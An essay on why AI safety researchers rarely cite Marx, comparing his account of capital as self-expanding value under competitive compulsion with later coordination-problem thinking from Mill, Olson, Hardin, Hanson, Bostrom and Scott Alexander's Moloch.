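# Why AI safety researchers rarely cite Marx

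## The question, and Marx's account of capital (1848–1867)

Karl Marx (1818–1883) was a German philosopher, economist and revolutionary. He wrote the *Communist Manifesto* (1848) with Friedrich Engels, and in 1867 he published the first volume of *Capital*, a study of how an economy run for profit works. One of the book's main claims is that capital is a process with its own logic, which even its owners have to follow to remain owners. Some AI safety researchers have recently described companies, markets and states in much the same way, as arrangements that people built and may no longer be able to steer, but they rarely seem to mention Marx.

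The AI safety field consists of the researchers, institutes, funders and forums concerned with severe harm from advanced AI, including human extinction and loss of control. In the field's best-known scenario, one very capable system pursues a goal its makers never intended.

Structural AI risk covers harm that arises from competition, incentives and institutions around AI, and it requires neither such a system nor a malicious user. Suppose five companies build similar products and each would rather test for another six months. A company that waits alone loses its customers to the other four, so all five release early. One hypothesis of this kind, gradual disempowerment, holds that people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture step by step as AI replaces their work in each.

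In *Capital Volume One*, Marx wrote that capital in practice takes as much notice of the "final depopulation of the human race" as of the chance that the earth will fall into the sun. A few lines later he added that this does not depend on the good or ill will of the individual capitalist, because free competition leaves him no choice. A paper on structural risk from AI could open with the same two thoughts, that nobody intends the catastrophe and that decent people bring it about because their rivals would do so anyway. The similarity alone does not show that anyone borrowed from Marx or ought to have cited him.

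### Five explanations and what each predicts

There are several reasons why an author might leave out a predecessor, and they leave different traces in what he publishes.

The simplest explanation is independent invention, meaning that the field reached its ideas from other sources and owed Marx no citation. If so, its papers should cite those sources, and its ideas should resemble them at least as closely as they resemble Marx's. This explanation is less convincing for authors who wrote after somebody had publicly pointed out the parallel, because they may have had another reason to leave Marx out.

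Political coding means that authors don't cite Marx because they themselves associate him with a political camp or with communist states. This explanation predicts that people who know his work will avoid citing it, so the evidence has to start with some sign that they know it, such as a book review or an old blog post. A writer who has never read *Capital* may also avoid citing Marx because of these associations, but that writer's reference list will look the same as that of someone who never thought of Marx. Only what they wrote elsewhere can distinguish the two cases.

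The audience-management hypothesis is that authors see the parallel but leave it out to keep the trust of funders, officials or readers. If so, they should mention Marx in their academic work but not in their policy work. A fair test compares what the same author, or at least the same group, writes for different audiences. Otherwise, a difference between journals and policy briefs may only mean that philosophers write the journal articles and economists write the briefs.

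The most respectable explanation is that the two accounts disagree in substance, so citing Marx would mislead readers. If this were the reason, we would expect some author to have set out the parallel and said where it breaks down. Not mentioning Marx is poor evidence for this explanation, even where the disagreement is real.

Disciplinary distance would explain the lack of citations to Marx as part of a wider pattern, in which AI safety researchers cite few social theorists of any politics. This can be tested by checking how often they cite Max Weber on bureaucracy and Karl Polanyi on markets. If both are as rare as Marx, there is little left for a political explanation to account for, but regular citations to them and not to him would count against disciplinary distance.

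Several of these explanations may be true at once, even for one person. Citation counts can help test some of them, but to judge whether the theories differ, we need to know what Marx argued. "Capitalism is out of control" is too vague a summary for that comparison.

### Money that returns as more money

The fourth chapter of Marx's *Capital Volume One* starts with two ordinary uses of a market. A peasant sells a quarter of corn for £3 and buys clothes with the money. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The peasant sells in order to buy, and he is done once he has his clothes. A merchant buys 2,000 pounds of cotton for £100 and resells it for £110. He buys in order to sell, M–C–M, and both starts and ends with money.

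One sum of money differs from another only in amount, so the merchant has no reason to buy and resell unless he ends up with more than he started with. If he only wanted to keep his £100, he could hoard it as a miser does. Marx therefore writes the full form as M–C–M′, where M′ = M + ΔM, the sum advanced plus an increment. He calls the increment, £10 in the cotton example, surplus-value.

Only the first circuit has a limit. The peasant's need for clothes lies outside the market and limits how much he sells. The owner of capital has no such limit, because £110 is as finite as £100 was and he has the same reason to increase it. If he spends the money on himself, it is no longer capital, and if he locks it in a chest, it earns nothing. It stays capital only while he keeps it circulating, so the end of each circuit is the beginning of another. Marx found this distinction in Aristotle, who held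 that household management is limited by what a household needs, while the art of making money has no limit.

Marx uses "capital" more narrowly than people usually do, to mean value that someone advances in order to get back more value. Capital in this sense is a process and a relation between people, whereas an accountant might list a loom or a bank balance as capital even if nobody uses it.

Marx's most quoted phrase for the process, "automatic subject", does not appear in the common English text. According to The Nation (2025), only three major English translations of the first volume exist. Samuel Moore and Edward Aveling, who made the earliest in 1887 under Engels's supervision, wrote that value "assumes an automatically active character". The German is *automatisches Subjekt*, which Bensch, in *Zum „Automatischen Subjekt“*, places on page 169 of the standard German edition. The Hobgoblin's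 *Marx, capitalism and the 'automatic subject'* quotes a closer English rendering, in which value becomes "transformed into an automatic subject".

How literally Marx meant "automatic subject" matters for any comparison with AI. Bensch takes "subject" literally and connects it with Hegel, for whom truth was subject as well as substance. Micaloni (2024), in *Automatic subject*, argues that "automatic" means able to move itself, not responding passively as a mechanism does. Marx gives some reason for caution about a literal reading. In the same passage he jokes that value lays golden eggs, and he ends the chapter by calling M–C–M′ the formula of capital as it appears at first sight, within circulation.

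This first impression leaves out production. The opening chapter of Marx's *Capital Volume II* sets out three stages. The capitalist buys materials and hires workers, has them make something worth more than what went into it, and then returns to the market to sell the product. People carry out every step, so if capital moves by itself, it does so in the sense that no participant chose the rule they all follow.

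Marx calls the owner "capital personified and endowed with consciousness and a will". He supplies capital with a mind by taking the expansion of value, which is what the circuit consists of, as his private aim. But Marx says the owner functions as a capitalist only in so far as this aim is his sole motive. This condition describes a role, and the chapter does not deny that the same man may have other motives in the rest of his life.

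### Why an owner cannot stop

In the chapter on turning surplus-value into new capital, Marx explains why an owner who has turned £100 into £110 cannot live on the £10 each year for long and leave the rest as it was. The amount of capital that a given kind of business requires keeps rising, and competition makes each capitalist feel the laws of the system as "external coercive laws", so he has to extend his capital to preserve it. Marx compares the capitalist's greed to a miser's, but attributes it to a social mechanism in which the capitalist is one of the wheels rather than to a personal quirk.

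An invented example shows how the pressure builds. Two clothmakers start with £100 each and both earn 10% profit each round. One reinvests all his profit and has £100 × 1.1ⁿ after n rounds, while the other spends his profit on himself.

| After round | Owner who reinvests | Owner who consumes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | £100 | £100 |
| 1 | £110 | £100 |
| 5 | £161 | £100 |
| 8 | £214 | £100 |
| 10 | £259 | £100 |

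After eight rounds, the second owner has lived better than the first, and his capital is intact. Suppose a new way of making cloth takes at least £200 to set up and cuts the cost of a roll from £1.00 to 90p. The first owner can afford it after the eighth round. He has more than twice as much cloth to sell as before, so he drops his price from £1.10 to 99p, which still leaves him his 10%. The second owner's rolls still cost him £1.00 each. Although he runs his workshop as he always did, he now loses a penny on every roll, and the loss comes out of his £100.

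In Marx's account, owners do not need to be greedy to accumulate. Some who dislike accumulation do it anyway because they fear their rivals, and those who do not accumulate eventually cease to be owners. After enough rounds of competition, the only owners left are those who behave like capital personified.

The example is harsher than Marx's own account because its owners either save everything or spend everything, and he knew that real owners do both. An owner who spent half his profit would still reach £163 after ten rounds. Marx takes his history of the Manchester trade from a Dr Aikin, who published in 1795. The early manufacturers lived like misers, and even in the first part of the eighteenth century, one who served his guests a pint of foreign wine could expect his neighbours' disapproval. Luxury had spread widely by the last thirty years of the century, and Marx remarks that a capitalist's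 spending and accumulation can grow together without either restricting the other. At a certain stage, displaying wealth even becomes a business necessity because it helps a man get credit. The second clothmaker might also borrow the money for the new works, which further weakens the example, but he would then have to earn the interest while competing with a rival who owed none.

### The potters and the mill owners

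Marx's chapter on the working day applies the same reasoning to hours of work. Suppose a worker needs six hours to produce value equal to his wage and works twelve. The value he produces in the other six hours is the employer's surplus. If one employer cuts the day to ten hours and pays the same wage, his surplus falls from six hours to four, a loss of one third, while his rivals lose nothing.

In early 1863, 26 firms that owned large potteries in Staffordshire, including Josiah Wedgwood & Sons, petitioned for a law to limit the working time of children and others. They deplored the evils of the existing system but wrote that it "would not be possible to prevent them by any scheme of agreement" among manufacturers, and concluded that legislation was needed. Marx reports the petition in a footnote, citing the first report of the Children's Employment Commission, from the same year.

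This is good evidence for Marx's point because it comes from the employers themselves, though employers also have an interest in blaming competition instead of themselves. The potters' request for a law makes their account more credible, because the law would have bound them too. A sceptic could answer that large firms often bear regulation more easily than their small rivals and may welcome it for that reason. Marx does not discuss the potters' motives. His argument requires only that they could not have shortened hours one by one, and they are plausible witnesses to that.

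In the same footnote Marx gives an example he considered much more striking. It dates from 1871, so he must have added it after the first edition. Cotton had become expensive, and the manufacturers of Blackburn agreed to run their mills for shorter hours for a fixed period. The richer ones, who combined spinning with weaving, used the fall in output to extend their own business and made large profits at the expense of the small employers. This is free riding, or taking the benefit of a joint effort while leaving the sacrifice to others. The small employers then turned to their own workers, urged them to agitate for a nine-hour day and promised money for the campaign. The Blackburn agreement had failed, as the potters had foreseen a voluntary agreement would.

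A law, too, has to bind everybody in practice. The Factory Act of 1833 capped young people's hours but let employers start, interrupt and resume their shifts at any moment within a fifteen-hour day, which made the cap almost impossible for inspectors to check. Marx describes how the manufacturers who did obey flooded Parliament with complaints about the "immoral competition of their false brethren", who broke the law and got away with it.

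Economists would now call the potters' situation a coordination problem, in which people acting separately reach a result that all of them would give up if they could bind one another. Marx had no such term, but the footnote describes every element of the problem. "All" here means only the owners of the 26 firms. The children who worked in the potteries, whose health the firms were sacrificing, were not parties to the failed agreement.

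### Marx's Moloch

Marx also used the image of Moloch, the god to whom parents sacrifice their children in the Hebrew Bible, in *Theories of Surplus Value*, a manuscript of 1861–63. The image later became famous in the AI safety field. In 2014 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander used the name differently, for the force behind multipolar traps, which are competitions where whoever sacrifices a shared value gains an edge, until everyone has sacrificed it.

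His subject there is interest. A lender hands over money and later receives more, without seeing what happens in between, so M–C–M′ shrinks to M–M′. Marx calls this the complete fetish because a relation between people has come to look like a property of a thing, as if money yielded interest the way a pear tree yields pears. He thinks the delusion is purest in compound interest, where each year's interest earns interest. Capital in this form, he writes, appears as "a Moloch demanding the whole world as a sacrifice", though a mysterious fate always keeps its demands from being met.

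*Theories of Surplus Value* is, according to its editors, the first and only draft of a planned fourth volume of *Capital*. The image of Moloch returns in the third volume, which Engels published after Marx's death. In *Capital Vol. III Part V*, Marx writes that interest-bearing capital claims ownership of all wealth that people can ever produce and that "all surplus-labour which the human race can ever perform belongs to it", then adds the one-word sentence "Moloch".

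The lines around it are largely a satire of Richard Price, an eighteenth-century writer on public debt. Price had calculated that a penny lent at 5% compound interest at the birth of Christ would since have grown to more than 150 million earths of solid gold. William Pitt's government drew on his ideas in its plan to pay off the national debt. Marx also cites the banker Josiah Child, who claimed that £100 at 10% would become £102,400 in seventy years. (That figure assumes that money at 10% doubles every seven years; exact yearly compounding gives about £79,000.) Marx thought Price had been dazzled by a geometrical progression and had mistaken capital for a number that increases by itself.

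Marx names several obstacles that such sums leave out. As techniques improve, existing machines and goods can be replaced with less labour, so they lose part of their value. The rate of profit falls as accumulation goes on, because machinery and materials take up a growing share of each investment while the gain comes only from labour. The number of workers is also limited, and each has only 24 hours in a day. A footnote gives the example of an industrialist who makes 15% on borrowed money, pays 5% in interest, lives on 5% and reinvests 5%. If his profit falls to 10%, the interest and his household expenses leave nothing to reinvest.

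The same objections apply to the example of the clothmaker who turned £100 into £259. It shows how a gap opens between two competitors over ten rounds, and isn't meant to be extended to a hundred.

In the two passages, Marx uses Moloch to describe a limitless demand that repeatedly goes unmet, and he doesn't mention rivalry between firms. He discusses that rivalry in the first volume, where he writes about the potters and the coercive laws of competition, but he doesn't call it Moloch in those chapters.

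### What Marx adds to competition

A writer could accept everything about the potters and the clothmakers and still hold a view far from Marx's. Marx held that competition brings out the laws of capitalist production and forces them on each owner, but does not create them. Three further claims of his account for most of the difference between the two views.

In Marx's account, the capitalist's gain comes from unpaid labour, which is what he means by exploitation. Workers sell their capacity to work for less than the value they create by working. Rivalry alone is therefore not enough to produce capital. In the chapter on accumulation, Marx borrows the economist Richard Jones's example of India, where most people at the time were peasants who farmed their own land. Their output could grow from year to year, but their tools and stores of food never took the form of a fund that someone else had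 saved and advanced to them. For Marx, capital appears when the means of production that workers use belong to someone else.

The second claim is that classes fight over the outcome, whereas in a pure coordination problem everyone loses and everyone would welcome a binding rule. Marx calls the normal working day the result of centuries of struggle between capitalists and workers. Between 1802 and 1833 Parliament passed five labour laws but voted no money to enforce them. From 1838 the factory workers made a ten-hour law their chief economic demand. The leaders of the manufacturers promised them one because they needed the workers' support against the Corn Laws, which kept grain prices high. The landowning Tories, whose rents the campaign against the Corn Laws threatened, began to denounce factory conditions. The result was the Act of 1844, which for the first time put the hours of adult women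 under legal control. The manufacturers who complained of rivals breaking the law helped bring the Act about, but in Marx's account they would not have succeeded alone.

Marx reports in a footnote that the small mill owners of Blackburn offered to pay for the workers' agitation because it would restrain the big owners. This slightly complicates his account, because an owner whom competition is ruining may find the workers useful, and a theory with only two sides does not easily explain that.

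The third claim is that the system will end. Marx calls the capitalist's existence transitory, because capitalist production is necessary only for a time. While it lasts, the capitalist forces people to produce for production's sake, and so builds the material basis for a higher form of society, whose principle is the full and free development of every individual. The third volume states more generally that the products of past labour dominate living workers only as long as the social relations of capital last. Marx therefore treats the compulsion as a fact about one kind of society, not as a law of nature or of rational action that would hold among any competitors, whoever owned the factories.

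All three claims rest on the premise that capital needs workers. Without their labour there is no surplus-value to accumulate, and workers can hope to force a ten-hour law, or something larger, on their employers because their employers need them. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis starts from the opposite assumption, that AI will take over the work and leave people with no labour that employers need and they could withhold.

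## How economists reached a similar result without Marx (1798–2014)

Well before Marx published *Capital*, economists were describing competitions that no participant could leave alone. Later economists developed the idea without using his theory, in a series of works that runs from an essay on population in 1798 to a book on AI in 2014. Independent invention is a serious explanation for the missing citations only if economists did develop the idea without Marx and writers on AI drew on their work.

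### Children and cattle

In *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798), the English clergyman Thomas Robert Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles every twenty-five years, as he believed the American population had done, while farmers can at best add a fixed amount to the food supply in each period. If both start at 1, the population would reach 512 after 225 years and the food supply 10. Long before that, hunger and disease would limit the population, unless people married later and had fewer children.

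Malthus wrote the essay against William Godwin, a philosopher who hoped for a society of equals. Malthus imagined such a society already in place and argued that population growth would soon split it again into owners and labourers. He expected the same pressure under any institutions. Marx, who despised Malthus, answered in *Capital* that every way of organising production has its own law of population, and that a general law holds only for plants and animals. He attributed the pressure to capitalism, under which he thought machines kept putting people out of work whatever the birth rate.

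The essay does not explain why a couple who accepted its arithmetic would still have another child. William Forster Lloyd, an Oxford professor of political economy, gave a reason in *Two Lectures on the Checks to Population* (1833). He asked why the cattle on common pasture were so stunted, and the grass so bare, compared with those in the enclosed fields next to it. A farmer who puts one more cow in his own field takes the grass from his other cows, so he stops when the field is full. If he puts the cow on the common, it takes most of its grass from other people's cows, so he has a reason to keep adding more.

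Suppose ten villagers have equal herds on a common. An extra cow is worth £10 to its owner, but the grass it eats lowers the combined value of the herds by £15. The owner bears only a tenth of that loss, £1.50, so he gains £8.50 while the village loses £5. The same is true for the other nine, and if all ten add a cow, each gains £10 but loses £15.

Lloyd's main subject was children. Each new worker lowers everyone's wages a little, and his parents bear only a small part of that loss. Lloyd also stated the principle generally. If two people share the product of their work equally, each keeps half of what his extra effort produces, so he has half the motive to make that effort. With three people the motive falls to a third, and in a large group it disappears.

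### Mill's nine-hour day

In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), John Stuart Mill applied similar reasoning to working hours. He was listing exceptions to the rule that governments should leave people alone because they are the best judges of their own interests. In this exception, people judge their interests correctly but can act on them only together, and their agreement does not hold unless the law enforces it.

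Mill supposes that factory workers could cut their day from ten hours to nine and still earn as much, or nearly as much, if they all did it. A worker who insisted on nine hours while the rest worked ten would lose his job or a tenth of his pay. If the rest kept to nine, a worker who worked ten would get "ten hours' wages for nine hours' work, and an hour's wages besides".

We can put this in a small table that scores how well one worker does. An hour's pay at the old rate counts as one point, and we assume an hour of free time counts as half a point.

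| | The others work nine hours | The others work ten hours |
|---|---|---|
| **He works nine hours** | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| **He works ten hours** | 11 | 10 |

He gains half a point by working ten hours, whatever the others do. Everybody else faces the same table, so they all work ten hours and get 10 points, although they could all have had 10.5. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised such a game in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each of whom gets a shorter sentence by testifying against the other, although both would do better if both kept silent.

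The workers face the same dilemma as long as they value the free hour at more than zero but less than one point. A worker who valued it at more than a point would take it whatever the others did, provided he could keep his job. Mill allowed for such differences. He thought it would be best if shorter hours became the custom and anyone who preferred to work ten hours could do so. But he expected so many to choose the extra pay that the others would have to follow, and they would all be back at long hours for no more money than before.

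Mill said he was not recommending a law on working hours, and that whether wages would fall was a question of fact. He applied the same argument to colonies where each settler seizes more land than he can farm. He also applied it to laws against theft, since no one gains by being the only person who doesn't steal, even though everyone gains if nobody does.

Mill's workers are in the same position as the potters who petitioned Parliament in Marx's footnote, except that the workers sell labour and the potters bought it. Mill can therefore explain long hours without class conflict. Marx quoted the *Principles* in *Capital*. Scott Alexander later quoted its passage on hours against Marx in a Slate Star Codex review of the philosopher Peter Singer's short introduction to Marx.

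### Olson's objection to Marx

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the American economist Mancur Olson disputed the common assumption that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. A member of a group bears the whole cost of his contribution but receives only a share of the benefit. If the contribution costs C, is worth V to the group and returns the fraction F of that value to him, he gains by contributing only when F × V is greater than C, whereas the group gains whenever V is greater than C.

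Suppose each worker who joins a campaign for higher pay gives up £5 in wages and adds £50 to the workforce's winnings, which everyone shares equally whether or not they joined. A worker's own contribution earns him £10 in a workshop of five, so he joins, but only 5p in a factory of 1,000. If all 1,000 joined, each would give up £5 and receive £50, but each is £4.95 better off staying at work while the others campaign.

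Olson concluded that large groups need either compulsion or "selective incentives", benefits that only contributors receive. A union may offer its members insurance, for example, or get the employer to hire only members. Small groups can sometimes manage without either, which gives a handful of large firms an advantage over their thousands of employees or customers.

Olson then applied this to Marx, who in his reading assumed that people pursue their own interests and inferred that they would act together as classes. Olson argued that rational workers would not take part in a revolution, whereas some critics had concluded from the lack of revolution in the industrial countries that Marx overrated how rational people are. A worker who would be better off under a workers' government will benefit from it whether or not he risked his life to bring it about, and his own effort is unlikely to decide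 the outcome. Owners have the same problem, because a manufacturer may want a government that favours manufacturers and still have no reason to spend his own money on getting one.

Olson's objection is consistent with Marx's coercive laws of competition and relies on the same reasoning. A pottery owner cannot shorten hours alone because his rivals would undersell him, and a worker who strikes alone loses his wages without changing anything. Marx applied this reasoning to owners, and Olson extended it to workers. If Olson is right, Marx's account of competition still holds, but his expectation that workers will end the system needs another basis.

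Marx partly answered this. He and Engels wrote in the *Communist Manifesto* that competition among workers keeps breaking up their organisation, but that the organisation comes back stronger each time. In *The Poverty of Philosophy* (1847), Marx wrote that English economists were amazed that workers gave up a good part of their wages to support their unions. He thought the workers had come to value the association more than the wages it was meant to protect. Workers with those values would not free ride, but Marx did not explain in enough detail how ordinary self-interested workers come to hold them.

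### The Marxists who used game theory

From the late 1970s, a group of academics known as the analytical Marxists tried to restate Marx's ideas in terms that philosophers and economists could check step by step. The best known were the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster, the Canadian philosopher G. A. Cohen and the American economist John Roemer. They disagreed about how many of Marx's ideas could be kept.

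Elster accepted that free riding was a problem for Marx. In *Making Sense of Marx* (1985) he defined class consciousness as the ability of a class to overcome it. Solidarity can help a class do this by changing what people want. In the table of working hours, suppose that a worker who does ten hours while the others keep to nine loses a point because he feels ashamed or his workmates stop being his friends. His result falls from 11 to 10, so he now prefers to keep to nine and get 10.5. If all the others work ten hours, there is no agreement to betray, and he still does better by joining them. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The workers can settle at either nine hours or ten, and they reach the better result if they trust one another enough.

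Repetition can also help, because workers who meet every day can punish a free rider later. Both answers show that rational people can act together as a class, but Marx had predicted that they would, which neither answer shows. Whether workers trust one another depends on factors such as how long they have worked together and how easily they can see who has stopped cooperating.

Roemer kept the concept of exploitation, which Marx had based on unpaid labour, but redefined it in *A General Theory of Exploitation and Class* (1982). Suppose a group left the economy with an equal share per head of society's productive property. Roughly, the group is exploited under capitalism if its members would then be better off and the people they left behind worse off. In his models, unequal ownership of that property produces exploitation whether owners hire workers or workers borrow the owners' capital.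 Unlike Marx's definition, Roemer's can cover people whose labour no owner wants.

Cohen defended more of Marx's theory of history. In *Karl Marx's Theory of History: A Defence* (1978), he argued that a society has the property relations it has because they help its productive powers to grow. This is a functional explanation, one that explains a thing by its effects, as when a biologist says birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly. Elster objected that biologists can point to natural selection, whereas Marxists usually have no mechanism to offer. He argued that an arrangement's usefulness to capitalists does not by itself explain why it exists. Cohen replied that we can have good evidence that something exists because of its effects before we know how the effects bring it about, as people did with animals' traits before Darwin. He thought game theory could help explain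 class struggles but not the slower historical process that sets the conditions for them.

All three gave up the labour theory of value as the basis for exploitation, so they could no longer explain the increment in M–C–M′ as Marx had. Elster went furthest, insisting on explaining social outcomes through the actions of individuals. On that view, capital can be an "automatic subject" only as a figure of speech. But he kept Marx's interest in results that people produce together without intending them.

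By the mid-1980s, writers could connect Marx with coordination problems in the language of modern economics, so unfamiliar terminology is a weaker excuse for not citing any Marxist. But on this subject, the part of Marx that Elster kept is so close to Mill and Olson that a writer who had read them might see little need for it.

### Hardin and the loss of conscience

The American biologist Garrett Hardin made Lloyd's common famous with "The Tragedy of the Commons", a 1968 article in *Science* that credited Lloyd with the example. Hardin, too, was mainly worried about population. He called for "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" to limit the number of children people have.

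The political scientist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that many villages had managed their pastures without privatising them or relying on the state. A 1517 rule in Törbel, Switzerland, forbade anyone to send more cows to the common alp than they could feed through the winter. Hardin later said he should have called his subject the unmanaged commons. Ostrom's cases are a serious objection to any claim that such competitions must end in ruin, though most involved a limited number of people who knew one another and could watch the pasture.

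Hardin went further than Lloyd and Mill by arguing that competition can eventually replace the people who regret its results, whereas Mill's workers regret the tenth hour for as long as they work it. In Hardin's example, a government appeals to people's consciences to have fewer children. Those who listen will have smaller families than those who do not. If children take after their parents in this respect, by inheritance or upbringing, each generation will contain fewer people who respond to such appeals.

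### Copied minds

Robin Hanson's *If Uploads Come First* (1994) applied this kind of selection to the labour market. Hanson had by then spent nine years in AI research, and he later became an economics professor. He thought engineers might learn to copy a human brain into a computer before they knew how to design an intelligent machine. Such a copy, or upload, would behave like the original person, and anyone with the hardware could copy it again.

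His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She agrees to be copied as long as the copy would earn enough to find life worth living. The copy needs no childhood or law school, and it can borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages. A few uploads who reason like this are enough to drive pay across the profession close to the lowest wage any of them accepts, because they keep agreeing to copies until it falls that far. Most of the other lawyers lose their jobs, and a large share of those still working are copies of one person.

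Few people today would work for bare subsistence wages, so their values might keep wages from falling that far. Hanson doubted this limit would last, because the uploads who accepted the least pay and still enjoyed being alive would make the most copies, and the copies would share their attitudes. Investors would speed this up by lending to the candidates with "the most extreme and pliable values", who would be most likely to repay.

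Even so, Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Those who copied themselves recklessly would run out of money, and those who were reluctant to copy themselves would lose ground. The winners would be the uploads who earned the highest long-term return on everything they had, including their leisure, and who gave up any "frills" that did not pay for themselves. Marx describes a similar selection in his account of accumulation, in which owners who consume their profits eventually cease to be owners. Hanson's uploads are workers as well as investments, so the selection acts on the workers' own minds.

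Hanson nevertheless argued against delaying uploads. He expected total wealth to rise even as wages fell, so people who held shares could stop working and still get richer. He advised readers to diversify their savings, and he preferred taxing uploads to banning them, though he admitted that governments are often bad at compensating losers. He also considered whether uploads might revolt and seize everyone else's property. He answered that many groups could take over a society if they coordinated, but they rarely do. His example was that short people have never risen up to kill the tall. This is close to Olson's argument against class revolution. But Hanson thought sharply separated classes, such as slaves, were more likely to rebel, so he recommended integrating uploads into ordinary society.

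Hanson cites "Malthusian Selection of Preferences", a 1990 article by the economists Ingemar Hansson and Charles Stuart, for the idea that selection shapes values. He cites the economist Julian Simon for the claim that knowledge grows faster in a larger population. He thanks many people, including the economist David Friedman and the novelist Vernor Vinge, and says that many of the discussions behind the essay took place on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people enthusiastic about radical new technology. He does not mention Marx. An essay with seven references leaves out many things its author knows, so the omission is not evidence that Hanson was avoiding Marx, but it does show that he could build the whole argument from other sources.

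### Bostrom's economy without people

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the darker side of this argument in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined a future in which minds can change and copy themselves, and those that spend resources on things they enjoy compete with others that spend everything on growth. Music, friendship and humour may have helped our ancestors to survive, but they might give a competitor no advantage there. Consciousness could disappear if minds found it more efficient to hand over their functions to specialised programs. Bostrom thought that preventing this might take a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A country that tried to protect the less efficient way of life on its own would fall behind the others.

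He returned to the problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the dangers of advanced AI to a wide audience. Much of it is about a single system gaining control, but one chapter deals with multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over. It compares human workers with horses. The number of horses in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s because tractors and cars replaced them. If machines can do every job for less than it costs to feed a person, wages may fall below subsistence.

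Unlike horses, people own capital and can organise politically. Bostrom uses "capital" in the ordinary sense of property that yields an income, and estimates that it earns about 30% of world income and labour about 70%. After full automation, nearly all income would go to capital. Owners could then become immensely rich without working, and a government could tax them to support everyone else.

He also describes clans that treat their wealth differently. Some spend it, some have so many descendants that each is poor, and a few save and limit their numbers. If the law protects property, the clans that save most come to dominate the economy, as "misers who own half the city and live under a bridge". Like the clothmaker who reinvests all his profit, they get ahead by not spending their wealth on themselves. Even the misers may lose ground if intelligent machines own property and earn a better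 return on it than people can. The machines' share of the economy would then approach 100%, although people's wealth could still grow in absolute terms.

Bostrom then considers the working machines, which may have minds. He argues that it hardly matters whether they are slaves or free wage workers, because competition leaves both with only what they need to keep going. In the worst case, which he calls "a Disneyland without children", the machines are not conscious and nobody is there to enjoy the economy's great wealth.

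Some of Bostrom's vocabulary sounds like Marx's. He writes of a "global proletariat", of human capitalists and of the "working-class machine". These words have long been in general use, so they are weak evidence that he was drawing on Marx, and he does not mention Marx in the main text of these passages. He describes the economic model as "most closely associated with the American economist Robin Hanson", and he uses Malthus's principle to explain why incomes might return to subsistence.

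Readers at the time saw the same influence. *Superintelligence 17*, a guide to the chapter for an online reading group, called Hanson perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely. The guide mentions socialism only in passing, when it quotes a proposal to give every citizen a portfolio of shares at eighteen, which its author likens to socialist land reform in Latin America with stock in place of land.

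Hanson also influenced Scott Alexander, who reviewed *The Age of Em*, Hanson's book about a world of uploads, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016). Alexander accepted most of the economics but disliked the result. He expected competition to leave uploads drugged and "lobotomized" until they could think only about their tasks. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that Alexander underestimated how useful ordinary human habits are. Workers who take breaks get more done, a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and love helps people form and keep relationships. His arguments make mindless first uploads seem less likely, but he said he could offer no long-term assurances.

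In the same review, Alexander wrote that his first reaction to Hanson's blog, in about 2008, was disbelief, but that Hanson had since influenced his thinking more than almost anyone else. He had therefore been reading Hanson for about six years when he wrote about Moloch.

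## Two indirect links to Marx: Ginsberg's poem and Nick Land (1955–2014)

Hanson's influence explains much of the economics in Alexander's essay about Moloch, but not its title or mood. The title comes from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, whose mother was a communist. The essay also discusses Nick Land, a British philosopher who spent the 1990s rewriting Marx's account of capital. Either Ginsberg or Land could have introduced the rationalist community to the idea of capital as a living power, without Marx's name attached. Much of the AI safety field grew from this community, the writers and readers around the sites LessWrong and Slate Star Codex.

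### Ginsberg's Moloch

Ginsberg wrote "Howl" in 1955. In the first part, he mourns friends and acquaintances he had seen go mad, take drugs or end up in asylums. In the second, he asks what "sphinx of cement and aluminum" ate their brains and imagination, and answers that it was Moloch. He describes Moloch's blood as running money, its fingers as ten armies, its soul as "electricity and banks", and its factories as dreaming in the fog.

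Jairus Banaji, a Marxist historian writing in Historical Materialism, reports that Ginsberg's own notes trace the name Moloch to Fritz Lang's silent film *Metropolis* (1927). In the film, the son of a city's ruler watches an accident in a machine hall and sees the machine turn into a temple whose mouth swallows the workers. The film is about class, but its ending, in which the ruler and a foreman shake hands, is not Marxist. To draw a parallel with the poem, Banaji also quotes Marx's lines describing compound interest as a Moloch, but he doesn't claim that Ginsberg knew them.

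Ginsberg knew about Marx. In "America", a poem in the same 1956 book as "Howl", the speaker says he has been reading Marx and remembers the communist meetings his mother took him to as a child. Another poem in the book, "Footnote to Howl", lists holy things. *Meditations on Mot*, a later LessWrong post that answers Alexander's essay in dialogue form, quotes its line "holy the fifth International holy the Angel in Moloch". The Internationals were federations of socialist and workers' organisations. Only four had existed by 1955, and Marx had helped to lead the first.

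His family background also suggests a less political reading. Ginsberg's mother, Naomi, suffered from severe mental illness and stopped attending her party's meetings because she believed the other members were out to get her. Ginsberg later said that "Howl" was really addressed to her. The asylums in the poem therefore come partly from private memory, although Banaji connects them with the way the American state treated anyone who did not conform.

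Banaji reads Moloch as American capitalism as a whole, including its army and its courts. He takes "heavy judger of men" to refer to the 1953 execution of Ethel and Julius Rosenberg, two communists convicted of conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. Many critics have read the poem similarly, as Alexander (2014) mentions in *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander accepts that capitalism is a big part of Moloch but thinks it "doesn't quite fit", and asks what capitalism has to do with the poem's cloud of hydrogen or its consciousness without a body.

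The hydrogen line is a weak objection, since the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and Banaji counts the military as part of capitalism. The other example is better, because Ginsberg also calls Moloch "the Mind" and says it entered his soul early, and neither description is easy to explain in economic terms. In any case, Alexander knew the anti-capitalist reading and chose a broader one.

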